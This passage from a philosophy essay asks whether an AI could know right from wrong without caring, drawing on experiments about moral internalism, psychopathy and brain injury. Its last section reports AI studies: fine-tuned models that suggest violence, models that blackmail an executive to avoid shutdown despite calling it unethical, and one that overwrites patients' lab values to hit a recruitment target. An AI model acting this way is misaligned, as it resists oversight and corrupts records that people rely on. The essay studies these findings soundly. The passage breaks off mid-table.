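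Strandberg and Björklund tested several versions of internalism against one another. Their 176 participants were nearly all students, with an average age of about 23. Almost half had studied some philosophy, but none had taken a course that covered internalism. The participants read about a woman called Anna who watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan and is not motivated "to any extent" to give money. Strandberg and Björklund asked them whether it *could be the case* that Anna thinks she is morally required to give.

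All participants answered this question for the basic story and four variations on it. A sixth scenario described a society whose citizens see such programmes and are never motivated to give.

| What participants read | "Yes, it could" | Version it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is unmoved, with nothing more said | 76% | Strong |
| Anna is mentally healthy | 79% | Defeasible, and perhaps rationality-conditional |
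| Anna is apathetic | 60% | Strong |
| Anna is deeply depressed | 79% | Strong |
| Anna is a psychopath | 42% | Unclear |
| Nobody in a society is moved to give | 72% | Community-based, but only weakly |

If most people were strong internalists, they would have answered no in every row. If they were defeasible internalists, they would have said yes when Anna was depressed and no when she was healthy, because only depression would excuse her lack of motivation. But the same share, 79%, said yes in both cases. Strandberg and Björklund conclude that ordinary intuitions don't support either version.

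They draw the same conclusion about rationality-conditional internalism, but their test of it is weaker. They assume that a healthy Anna meets Smith's condition because she has none of the disorders that he usually counts as irrational. Smith could reply that a healthy person can still fail to want what she believes she would want if she were fully rational. Nothing in the story shows whether Anna's desires fit her beliefs in this way.

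A reviewer pointed out that the citizens in the society scenario might ignore famines but keep their promises, in which case their moral judgements would often motivate them, as community-based internalism requires. Strandberg and Björklund therefore asked 101 more students about a society that classifies actions as right and wrong much as we do, but where nobody is ever moved by any of these classifications. Of these students, 81% said that its citizens could still think they were morally required to act. This society is similar to Lenman's planet Amorality, so most of the students apparently found possible what he finds absurd.

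Most people said no only in the psychopathy case. Strandberg and Björklund don't think the missing motivation explains this, since Anna was equally unmoved in the other stories. They suggest that participants without philosophical training think psychopaths can't make moral judgements at all, perhaps because they believe psychopaths can't empathise. If this is right, some people might deny that an AI makes moral judgements on the grounds that it lacks empathy, whatever it is motivated to do. They would deny this of the AI with *w* = 20, which protects the town, as well as the AI with *w* = 0.

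### Understanding, believing and thinking for oneself

Strandberg and Björklund also co-wrote the 2015 study, with three others, and it reached a rather different conclusion. In the new experiments, Anna is in a phone shop, choosing between two identical phones at the same price. The cashier tells her that if she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. Anna thinks that not choosing the left phone is the sort of thing she classifies as "morally wrong", but she doesn't have the slightest impulse to choose it, and she tells the cashier she doesn't care which phone she gets.

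This carefully excludes a hidden moral motive. The two phones are otherwise tied, like two factory plans with equal output, so even a faint concern for the children would decide Anna's choice.

In the main version, Anna lacks compassion and empathy and is strikingly egoistic. Each participant answered one of three questions about her. Of those asked whether she *understands* that it is wrong not to choose the left phone, 76% said yes, compared with only 46% for whether she *believes* it and 49% for whether she *herself thinks* it. Nichols had asked about understanding, but internalism is about what a person judges, which is closer to what she believes or thinks.

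Björnsson and colleagues then varied the reason for Anna's lack of motivation. They also tried a version in which she does have a moral motive, but her preference for a black phone outweighs it.

| What participants read about Anna | "She understands" | "She believes" |
|---|---|---|
| She feels torn, but prefers the other phone's colour | 85% | 80% |
| She is listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% |
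| She lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% |
| She is unmoved, and no reason is given | 55% | 36% |
| She calls acts "wrong" only because others do | 51% | 45% |

The first four rows look like what defeasible internalism would predict. People nearly always say Anna has the belief when something outweighs her motivation, usually say so when a crisis has blocked it, and mostly deny it when her lack of motivation is unexplained. Björnsson and colleagues tentatively conclude that most people have an internalist understanding of moral belief. However, only 36 to 43 people answered each question about the listless Anna and the Anna whose lack of motivation is unexplained, and some differences between neighbouring rows were not statistically significant.

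An externalist can explain the same pattern without any necessary connection between moral belief and motivation. Participants read only that Anna "classifies" acts as wrong, so they have to work out whether she believes what she says. Her indifference is a reason to doubt it, just as we would doubt a man who says his house is on fire and carries on reading. If participants learn that a crisis has left her listless, her indifference becomes a weaker reason for doubt. We would then expect more of them to credit her with the belief, even if they think that healthy people can believe an act is wrong and not care.

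Researchers could remove the doubt by telling participants that Anna really does believe the act is wrong, but they would then be assuming that someone can have a moral belief without motivation, which is what internalists deny.

The last row is awkward for externalists. In that story, Anna explicitly uses "wrong" in Hare's "inverted commas" sense, yet 45% of participants still said she believes that her choice is wrong, almost exactly the same share as for the Anna without empathy. Any metaethical theory can allow beliefs in this sense, so a yes to the belief question isn't good evidence that people are crediting Anna with a real moral judgement. Participants did distinguish the two cases when asked what she *herself thinks*, with yes answers falling from 49% to 20%.

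This result has some relevance to language models, because someone who says that a chatbot "believes" lying is wrong may mean only that it has learned what people call wrong. Asking her whether the chatbot itself thinks lying is wrong might better show whether she credits it with a moral judgement.

### Could she think it, and does she?

Most people sided with externalism in one study and leaned towards internalism in the other. The different stories and samples may explain this, but so may the different questions. Strandberg and Björklund asked whether Anna *could* think that she is required to give, while Björnsson and colleagues asked whether she *does* believe that her choice is wrong. Someone can consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second, because they may think that a person could make a moral judgement without being moved by it, but that the Anna in the second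 story probably hasn't.

Internalism is a claim about what is possible, so the question with "could" seems closer to it. Björnsson and colleagues avoided "could" because people also use it to talk about what they know. "It could be raining" usually means that our evidence doesn't rule out rain. Participants who read the question that way might have answered no because they thought it very unlikely that Anna felt any obligation. But this misreading would produce too many "no" answers, so it wouldn't explain why surprisingly many of Strandberg and Björklund's participants answered yes.

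*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* offers another explanation, that people have two notions of belief. A *thin* belief only represents something as true, while a *thick* belief also involves some feeling or commitment, such as liking the idea, endorsing it or acting to promote it. The paper illustrates the difference with Karen, a physics student whose parents taught her that the earth is the centre of the universe. She writes in an exam that the earth revolves around the sun, but she doesn't accept it. Nearly half of the people who read her story said she knows the earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it. When researchers asked instead whether she thinks so "at least on some level", far more people said yes.

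On this account, internalism is true of thick moral belief, externalism is true of thin moral belief, and the dispute between them is merely verbal. The factory AI would have a thin belief that poisoning the town is wrong, but not a thick one. The account fits the gap between "understands" and "believes" in the phone shop case quite well. It fits the third question less well. "Thinks" is supposed to bring out thin belief, but people were about as reluctant to say that Anna *herself thinks* her choice is wrong as to say that she *believes* it is. The word "herself" may have caused this reluctance by suggesting personal commitment.

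Even if the two sides are using "belief" differently, they can still discuss whether a very capable AI would have only thin moral beliefs or would come to have thick ones too, which is a question about machines rather than words.

### Do people expect intelligent machines to care?

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) report nine preregistered studies of what the public expects of such an AI. They give a total of 3,895 participants, mostly British, though the samples they list add up to 3,913. In the early studies, participants who read about a more intelligent AI rated it as more moral, which could mean either that it knows more about morality or that it cares more.

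Each of the 353 participants in Study 2a read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, described as having either extremely high or very low intelligence. Myers and Everett told them to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards. This definition is close to Bostrom's and does not specify which goals the agent has.

Participants then rated the agent on scales from 1 to 7. Myers and Everett averaged three ratings to measure *moral competence*: how much the agent knows about moral norms, how well it predicts the good and bad outcomes of its actions, and how well it can justify them. They averaged three more to measure *moral motivation*: how concerned the agent is to avoid harm, how motivated it is to help others, and how fair it is. The unmoved AI would score high on moral competence and low on moral motivation.

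High intelligence raised both ratings. To show by how much, Myers and Everett report partial eta squared,

> η²ₚ = variation due to the manipulation / (variation due to the manipulation + unexplained variation)

The unexplained variation is the variation among people who read the same description. For moral competence the value was 0.50, so the level of intelligence described accounted for half of the variation that remained after setting aside the difference between Tom and OmegaAI. For moral motivation it was 0.16, or about a sixth. This effect is much smaller but still substantial, given that the description mentioned only skill at reaching goals. The researchers found no sign that it differed between Tom and OmegaAI.

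Study 3 directly asked 365 participants how a breakthrough that took Tom or OmegaAI from very low intelligence to superintelligence would change the agent's other qualities. They answered on sliders from −50 (a drastic reduction) to 50 (a drastic increase). Cohen's *d* is the average expected change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers were spread. For OmegaAI, *d* was 1.25 for moral competence and 0.92 for moral motivation. If the standard deviation for motivation had been 20 points, the average expected increase would have been about 18 points. The results for Tom were very similar.

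In Study 3, participants expected the superintelligent OmegaAI to be more trustworthy (*d* = 0.78) but also more dangerous (*d* = 0.46). Those who expected a larger increase in moral motivation tended to expect more trustworthiness and less danger. In the other studies, greater intelligence sometimes increased perceived danger, sometimes reduced it, and sometimes had no apparent effect.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the results for motivation. First, the question about fairness also asked whether the agent makes sure it is "unbiased and impartial", which sounds partly like a skill. A person could give OmegaAI a high score for calculating accurately without thinking that it cares about anyone. Second, the comparison in Study 2a was with an AI of *very low* intelligence. People may have doubted that such a system could be concerned about anything, in which case its low score doesn't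 show that they think moral motivation keeps growing with intelligence.

Participants may also have been generalising from AI products they had used, whose makers train them to be helpful and harmless. Myers and Everett accept that more capable systems currently tend to match human moral views better, but they attribute this mainly to deliberate safety work. They worry that people who attribute it to intelligence will see less need for that work, and so undermine the pattern they rely on. This concern is plausible, but the studies didn't measure support for safety research.

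### Likely and possible

Myers and Everett describe their participants as resisting the orthogonality thesis, but they also note that the thesis is compatible with a correlation between intelligence and moral behaviour. Similarly, someone can expect most clever machines to care about right and wrong without accepting internalism.

A strong internalist and an externalist can give the same ratings of how likely an AI is to care about morality. Suppose Ada and Ben consider 100 highly capable AIs that all answer moral questions correctly. Both expect 80 of the AIs to give moral considerations some weight and 20 to give them none, and both think far fewer feeble AIs would give them any weight. They would therefore move Myers and Everett's sliders to the same place. Although they expect the same behaviour from every AI, Ada, an externalist, says that the 20 unmoved AIs know right from wrong and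 don't care, while Ben, a strong internalist, says that those 20 only appear to make moral judgements.

A strong internalist could also expect all 100 AIs to be unmoved, and would then say that none of them makes moral judgements. So whether people expect clever AIs to behave well or terribly doesn't show whether they think an AI could know right from wrong and not care.

To learn about both beliefs, researchers could describe an OmegaAI that answers every moral question correctly but ignores the answers when deciding what to do. They could then ask how surprising such a machine would be and, separately, whether it could think it was doing wrong. Strandberg and Björklund asked a question like the second about humans, and Myers and Everett asked one like the first about machines, but neither study asked the same people both questions.

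## Clinical evidence from psychopathy and brain injury

Nichols made up the psychopath in his survey, but some real people seem to know right from wrong without acting on it. If even one of them makes a moral judgement and has no motivation to act on it, strong internalism is false, whatever anyone finds conceivable. Philosophers have concentrated on psychopaths and people with a particular kind of brain injury. Rationality-conditional internalism may be compatible with both cases, because these people may also plan badly, overlook things or fail to learn from punishment. If so, their lack of moral motivation may be another symptom of practical irrationality, which the thesis allows.

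### Patients with ventromedial damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. Adults who suffer damage there often keep their intelligence and memory but behave so irresponsibly that neurologists speak of "acquired sociopathy". In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man known as EVR. After surgeons removed a brain tumour, he still did well on intelligence tests, but he lost his savings in a bad business venture and his marriage broke up.

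Damasio and his colleagues asked EVR to suggest ways of handling awkward social situations, predict what would follow, and reason about moral dilemmas. He did about as well as healthy people. In another test, patients looked at emotionally charged pictures, such as photographs of injured people, while electrodes measured how much they sweated. Healthy people sweat slightly more when they see such pictures. The patients mostly didn't, though they responded normally to simple stimuli such as a loud noise.

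In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies used these findings to argue that the patients are "walking counterexamples" to internalism, because they have normal moral beliefs but aren't inclined to act on them. She also argued that if internalists add enough exceptions to accommodate the patients, their thesis is too weak to be interesting, and if they don't, it is false.

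The evidence that the patients lack motivation is rather indirect. Sweating is a sign of arousal, whereas motivation here means a disposition to act. An experienced nurse may no longer sweat at the sight of an injury and still be strongly moved to treat it. The patients' behaviour is also hard to interpret. EVR's losses show poor judgement in running his own life, but they don't show that he lacked even a faint inclination to keep a promise or help a neighbour, which is all that strong internalism requires.

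Kennett and Fine, in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, question both halves of the argument. Roskies lists three replies found in their work. Two deny that such people make real moral judgements, either because they lack moral concepts or because they use moral words only in Hare's "inverted commas" sense. The third is that they are in fact motivated.

Another reason for caution is that the dilemmas test judgements about what a character in a story ought to do, whereas internalism mainly concerns judgements of the form "I ought to do this". EVR might reason perfectly about whether a poor man should steal medicine for his wife, yet never judge that he himself ought to be at work by nine.

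### Do the patients believe what they say?

Michael Cholbi makes unusually large concessions in his reply. He accepts that the patients reason normally about morality, understand moral concepts and aren't motivated, but he doubts that they *believe* the moral claims they assent to. Roskies answers him point by point in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006).

Cholbi suggests that the patients may only be reasoning hypothetically. Someone can work out that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies replies that hypothetical reasoning can't explain how the patients answer a plain question such as "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" To reach the usual answer, they must hold at least one moral claim outright.

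Cholbi also argues that what a person says is only part of the evidence for what she believes. Roskies reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Nobody believes that an act is right unless she behaves as people with that belief characteristically behave.
2. People who believe that an act is right are characteristically motivated to do it.
3. So a person who isn't motivated to do it doesn't believe that it is right.

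Her objection concerns the word "characteristically". If it means "always", the second premise is just internalism, which the patients' cases were supposed to test. If it means "usually", some believers can behave uncharacteristically, and the patients may be among them. She adds that the argument would make it impossible for people to act irrationally against their own beliefs.

His last argument is that the patients are bad at interpreting other people's minds, so we shouldn't trust their reports about their own. But the tests they fail involve spotting a faux pas, which requires working out how a remark will make somebody feel. They pass ordinary tests of understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Roskies also denies that knowing one's own belief requires being able to attribute it to others. Fermat presumably knew that he believed his last theorem even when he had no grounds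 for attributing that belief to anyone else.

Her own view is that people need the ventromedial cortex to learn moral concepts but not to keep or use them, and that damage in adulthood disconnects moral thought from the systems that produce emotion and action. She compares these patients to people with hippocampal damage, who have trouble forming new memories but still remember their earlier lives. Her view fits a finding that people who suffer ventromedial damage early in life are impaired in their moral knowledge as well as their conduct.

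Roskies seems to have the stronger argument about belief. Cholbi's strongest reason for denying that the patients have moral beliefs is that these supposed beliefs don't affect how they act, which convinces only people who already expect moral beliefs to affect action. Björklund and colleagues report Antti Kauppinen's general worry that philosophers' conceptual commitments will govern how they interpret the data in this literature. The worry also applies to Roskies, since a missing skin response looks to her like missing motivation partly because she expects that people can have moral beliefs without being motivated by them.

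If she is right about everything, her patients resemble the factory AI that lost its *w* of 20 to a memory fault. Strong internalism can't allow for such patients. Defeasible internalism can, because the patients have an injury. A community-based version that counts a person's own past can too, because the patients used to care.

Whether rationality-conditional internalism allows for these patients with brain injuries depends on how well they make other decisions. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested this with a card game. Players who draw ten cards from a bad deck typically win $1,000 and lose $1,250, while those who draw ten from a good deck win $500 and lose $250. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks. The patients tend to keep drawing from the bad ones, and some do so even after they can say which decks are bad.

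These patients fail to act on what they know about their own money as well as on what they know about right and wrong, which gives the rationality-conditional internalist an independent reason to call them practically irrational. Their failure with money also makes them poor models for the unmoved AI, which would work out the best deck and keep drawing from it.

### Psychopaths and the difference between moral and conventional rules

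Psychopaths usually have no injury, and many seem never to have cared about other people. A version of internalism that counts only the judge's own earlier motivation can't account for those who never did. Clinicians generally diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2. The usual threshold is 30 points out of 40.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventional ones. Most people think that talking in class, which breaks a conventional rule, would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child, which breaks a moral rule, would still be wrong. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other inmates of secure psychiatric hospitals and found that the psychopaths drew this distinction much less clearly.

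Kennett and Fine argue that evidence of this kind suggests psychopaths' apparent moral judgements are too inconsistent to show a real grasp of moral concepts. If they are right, psychopaths are not counterexamples to any version of internalism, because they don't make the judgements that are supposed to motivate.

But Blair's psychopaths, surprisingly, tended to mistake conventional rules for moral ones. They judged talking in class to be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Patients who wanted to leave a secure hospital had an obvious reason to condemn every kind of rule-breaking, whatever they believed.

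Eyal Aharoni and colleagues therefore changed the task in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that half of the acts were morally wrong and half only conventionally wrong, so the prisoners could no longer condemn every act equally. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

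Neil Levy objects in *Psychopaths and blame* that the new format made the task easier. A prisoner who can identify the moral half can put everything else in the other pile without thinking about it. Levy also points out that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' responses, and that the emotional part of the psychopathy score *did* predict worse performance. He thinks that clever people can do well by noticing patterns in how others use words. (The same suspicion arises about language models, which have seen many more of those patterns than any prisoner.)

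### What Cima and colleagues measured

The title of a Dutch study by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, almost describes the unmoved AI. Cima and colleagues compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Participants read 21 moral dilemmas. Seven were "impersonal", such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, and 14 were "personal", such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

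All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more often than the personal ones, with no significant difference between the groups (F(2, 69) = 0.21, p = 0.81). Earlier research had found that patients with ventromedial damage are unusually willing to endorse personal harms that save more lives. Cima and colleagues tested whether psychopaths, who also have blunted emotions, share this willingness, and found no clear sign that they do.

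Fourteen people are too few to establish that psychopaths judge normally. On four of the eleven personal dilemmas where the harm benefits others, the psychopaths said yes more often than the other groups by 20 to 40 percentage points. For a dilemma on which people split evenly, a gap of 30 points between 14 psychopaths and 35 healthy men would just miss the usual threshold for significance. (It is also unclear how psychopathic the 14 were. The study used a threshold of 26 and reports a mean score of 27.08 with a standard deviation of 8.61, which is impossible if all the scores were between 26 and 40.)

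After each dilemma, Cima and colleagues asked "Would you do it?", which is a question about choice rather than moral judgement. The two can differ, as in research cited in *Rational, emotional, or both?* that links psychopathy to choosing harmful acts for the greater good, but not to judging those acts morally right. Cima and colleagues also asked directly how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. The psychopaths scored 276 on this questionnaire, the healthy men 286 and the other offenders 290, and these differences weren't significant either.

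The study offers less support for the second half of its title, that psychopaths don't care. The evidence for this is mainly their crimes and the fact that their levels of the hormone cortisol didn't rise significantly during a stress test. But the other offenders had also committed murders and sexual assaults, and nobody infers that they had no moral motivation. The psychopaths, like Nichols's John, may have had a faint reluctance that something else outweighed. A stress test shows even less about what a person is disposed to do for moral reasons.

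Later research has made psychopaths' moral knowledge look less complete. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* suggests that standard dilemmas miss the gaps because they test abstract principles. In samples of ordinary people, it found that psychopathic traits affected judgements about causing distress.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some American online workers said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy affects both what people think society condemns and what they themselves condemn. Someone who knows that society condemns fraud but personally sees nothing wrong with it isn't an amoralist, because he has no judgement against fraud that could fail to motivate him.

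### Planning, attention and punishment

If some psychopaths do make moral judgements without being motivated by them, the rationality-conditional internalist has to show that these psychopaths are practically irrational, and there is plenty of evidence to draw on. Hervey Cleckley's classic clinical description of psychopathy, which *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* summarises, includes failing to plan ahead and to learn from punishment. Hare describes a man who went to buy beer for a party, found he had forgotten his wallet, and bludgeoned the shopkeeper to avoid paying.

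Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that psychopaths don't understand what it is to have an end, or the reasons that come with having one. For example, someone who wants to stay out of prison has a reason not to attack a shopkeeper over some beer, apart from what he owes the shopkeeper. On this view, psychopaths fail to respond to moral reasons because they respond badly to reasons in general.

Heidi Maibom's 2005 defence of moral rationalism relies on narrower deficits. Experiments suggest that psychopaths pay little attention to anything outside their current focus and find it hard to shift their attention. They also react abnormally to punishment while pursuing a goal, and once they have learned what brings reward or punishment, they are slow to adjust when it changes. Someone with these deficits could become so absorbed in getting what he wants that he loses track of other people's welfare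 and of moral rules.

Maibom herself reports much of the evidence on the other side. Psychopaths feel pain and fear, and learn normally from punishment in simple tasks. Their bodies usually react normally to pictures of attacking snakes and pointed guns. She doesn't think they have a general impairment of decision-making, so she is wary of Kennett's sweeping conclusion. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti went further in 2016 and denied that psychopaths have impaired practical reason.

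When Harma Meffert and colleagues told psychopaths to empathize with someone whose hand was being slapped, brain areas associated with empathy responded normally. Jean Decety and colleagues found that psychopaths' first electrical brain response to another person's suffering was normal, but that the later response, a sign of continued attention, was much weaker. Psychopaths apparently notice suffering and then lose interest in it, which could be a failure of attention or a sign that they don't care.

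Narrow attention explains why someone *overlooks* a moral consideration, but not why he is unmoved after considering it. Suppose one factory AI has *w* = 20 but skips its moral check when time is short, while another always makes the check but has *w* = 0. Both choose plan A, which would poison the town. If an engineer reminds them that plan A is wrong, the first switches to plan B and the second carries on. The deficits Maibom describes fit the first AI best. A psychopath who agrees, calmly and without distraction, that his plan is wrong but still feels no reluctance is more like the second.

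The internalist needs evidence that a fault in psychopaths' reasoning is what stops their moral judgements from motivating them. Showing that psychopaths are irrational in some respect isn't enough, because a man may gamble recklessly and also not care about his neighbours without one fault explaining the other. Researchers could test this by helping psychopaths keep all the relevant considerations in mind, then measuring whether those who judged an act wrong became less willing to do it.

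### From clinical cases to machines

Even a successful defence would do little to rule out an AI that knows right from wrong and does not care. Maibom mostly describes failures of instrumental rationality, and a capable AI by definition doesn't have those failings. An internalist who discounts psychopaths as counterexamples because they plan badly can't use the same reason to discount an AI that plans very well.

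| | Moral answers | Moral motivation | Practical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with ventromedial damage | Mostly normal | Apparently reduced | Often poor |
| Psychopaths | Mixed results | Apparently weak | Often poor, but not in everything |
| The unmoved AI | Correct | None | Excellent |

Neither human group combines all three features of the unmoved AI, and the way researchers find psychopaths makes it unlikely that they would come across such a person. Only eight of the checklist's 20 items belong to the factor that covers callousness, lack of remorse, shallow emotion and manipulation. Much of the rest concerns impulsiveness, unrealistic goals and a history of trouble. Someone with no conscience and perfect self-control could score the full 16 points on the first eight items and nothing on the others, which is far below 30. Clinicians wouldn't call her a psychopath. The habit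 of recruiting from prisons and secure hospitals makes this worse, since people who plan well are better at staying out of them. (In the Dutch study, the seven psychopaths with known IQs averaged about 82.)

Psychologists could look outside prison for people with low concern for others and good self-control. But if moral indifference and poor planning still went together, the link might be specific to human brains. The ventromedial cortex seems to help turn several kinds of judgement into action, so an injury there can affect both whether a person keeps her promises and how she manages her money. Losing both abilities together doesn't show that one requires the other. Railton has cited psychopaths' cognitive deficits to support his claim that moral and general learning are entangled. These deficits are some evidence for that claim in humans, but, as Dung allows, intelligence and goals might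 be independent in AI systems even if they aren't in humans.

The inference would be better in the other direction, because one person who sincerely judged that she ought to keep her promises, and planned and learned as well as anyone, but had no inclination to keep them would show that such a mind is possible. She would refute strong internalism and any rationality-conditional version that counts good planning and learning as enough for practical rationality. An internalist with a more demanding standard of rationality could still call her irrational. No study described here has found such a person. A study would have to rule out even a faint, outweighed motive, and measurements of sweat or cortisol can't do that.

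## Experiments on AI systems

Real language models have no separate number like the factory AI's *w*, so researchers compare a model's answers about right and wrong with its conduct. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes *analytical* competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from *practical* competence, the disposition to act on them. An unmoved AI would have excellent analytical competence in ethics and no practical competence.

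### How well models reason about ethics

Lazar thinks the best current models probably reason about morality better than the median human. In 2025, he and his colleagues gave people and language models twelve written cases to analyse. Human judges who didn't know which answers came from models rated the models' answers at least as highly as the people's. When the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases, the models did somewhat worse. In a later study with 1,000 cases, such detail barely changed which morally relevant facts the models identified.

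Researchers at New York University and the company Scale AI got a less favourable result with a test called MoReBench. Philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for each case, and the best models scored only about 60–70%. But nobody knew how a human would have scored, so Lazar and Menghang Zhu asked models to do the philosophers' task of writing the criteria. The models scored as high as 89%, and their criteria were often less ambiguous than the philosophers'. The models' scores on the original task also rose after Lazar and Zhu removed the ambiguities from the human criteria.

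These tests mostly use short written cases, and Lazar points out that whoever summarizes a situation in 500 words has already done most of the work of noticing what matters. A follower of McDowell would expect an unmoved AI to be bad at that noticing.

Lu sets a higher standard. He would credit a machine with an ethics of its own only if its moral responses were new and taught people something, like AlphaGo's play. AlphaGo found strategies in Go that professionals then studied and adopted, whereas Deep Blue won at chess by searching through moves under rules that people had written. Marking criteria that improve on a philosopher's might be a small step towards Lu's standard, though a model could also have learned from people how to write clear criteria. If Lu is right that current models don't reason morally, they lack moral judgement for reasons unrelated to motivation, and none of the experiments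 below could be a counterexample to any version of internalism.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention that it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and called for the eradication of humanity.

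The altered model behaved like this only some of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the rate as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. They could usually avoid it by stopping the training early, when the model had already learned most of the coding task.

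Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for wrong answers without showing it any bad examples.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows how to measure a model's knowledge of right and wrong separately from its choices. In the paper, GPT-5.2 answered multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned answer. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time. When asked which answer a misaligned AI would choose, it identified that answer 99% of the time, so it could tell the answers apart. Fine-tuning like Betley's made models choose the misaligned answers more often. To show that these models still knew right from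 wrong, one would have to ask them the second question too.

Most follow-up studies have measured something else. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models after fine-tuning on thirteen datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in different ways. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to discrimination, but none is a failure to tell right from wrong. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked models what they intended and how harmful they were. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained them again on correct answers or secure code. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

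| Average over three sizes of GPT-4.1 | Harmful answers | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The models broadly recognised what had happened to them. But the second row is striking, because those models professed good intentions and still gave quite harmful answers. (The gap may look larger than it is, since Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the worst of ten answers to each provocative question.)

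In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested versions of Qwen 2.5 32B that behaved harmfully after fine-tuning. When shown descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI, the versions fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice nearly always picked the misaligned one as more like themselves. Those fine-tuned on insecure code, security advice or legal advice picked the aligned one every time. When shown one of its own harmful answers beside a substitute, the insecure-code version recognised its own only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

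Weckauff and colleagues also asked the models to rate how harmful various answers were, which comes closer to a test of moral knowledge. The models rated harmful answers too low and harmless ones too high. Any poor rater's scores fall closer to the middle of the scale, so this is weak evidence that fine-tuning had damaged the models' moral sense.

Better, though indirect, evidence suggests that the knowledge survives. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern of activity, which they called a "toxic persona", and could suppress the bad behaviour by turning that pattern down. Further training on about 200 harmless examples also suppressed the behaviour. That seems far too few to teach a model ethics from scratch, so the examples probably restored the influence of something it had already learned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026)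 fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an internal signal for honesty extracted from the original model raised the score to 79.4%, so the fine-tuned model could evidently still use that signal.

A strong internalist can accept all of this by saying that the altered models no longer make moral judgements, or that they do and still have some moral motivation. The second option would explain why GPT-4o answered most questions decently. A defeasible internalist can also call the models broken, because their makers first trained them to act on moral considerations and the fine-tuning then interfered, though by the standard of the latest training they are working perfectly. The versions of Qwen that believed they were the aligned AI resemble the factory AI that believes its *w* is 20 when it is 0. By Smith's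 test, they may be irrational in a way that only an outsider can see.

None of these models is a very good example of the unmoved AI, though. The factory AI with *w* = 0 poisons the town because it gains ten units. A chatbot that recommends violence to a bored stranger gains nothing, so it looks more like the Satanic AI with *w* = −20 than like one that is indifferent to wrongness.

### Condemning an act and doing it

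Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of "agentic misalignment" in 2025 that comes closer. Models from several developers handled the email of a fictional company. When they learned that an executive planned to shut them down, some threatened to expose his affair. Some wrote in their reasoning that the threat was unethical and then sent it. Other researchers have since reproduced the blackmail in variants of the scenario, at rates that depend considerably on the model and the wording of its instructions. The scenario left the models few honest ways to protect themselves, and some of them suspected a test, so the rates are a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary offices.

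Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, used more ordinary pressure. In one of their 40 scenarios, a model has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. The records contain 55 patients, but 25 of them have a laboratory value of 10.5, above the limit of 10, so only 30 qualify. The model can invite 30 people and miss the target, or it can change the records. Minimax-M2.7 treated the 25 values as probable data entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them all.

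Li and colleagues ran twelve models from 2025 and 2026 through two versions of each scenario. One version required the result, while the other only described it as desirable. A panel of four AI models graded the runs, and no human checked the grades. Afterwards, each model graded its own bad runs without being told to defend them.

| Model | Valid runs | Runs with a deliberate violation | Violations the same model later judged unethical |
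|---|---|---|---|
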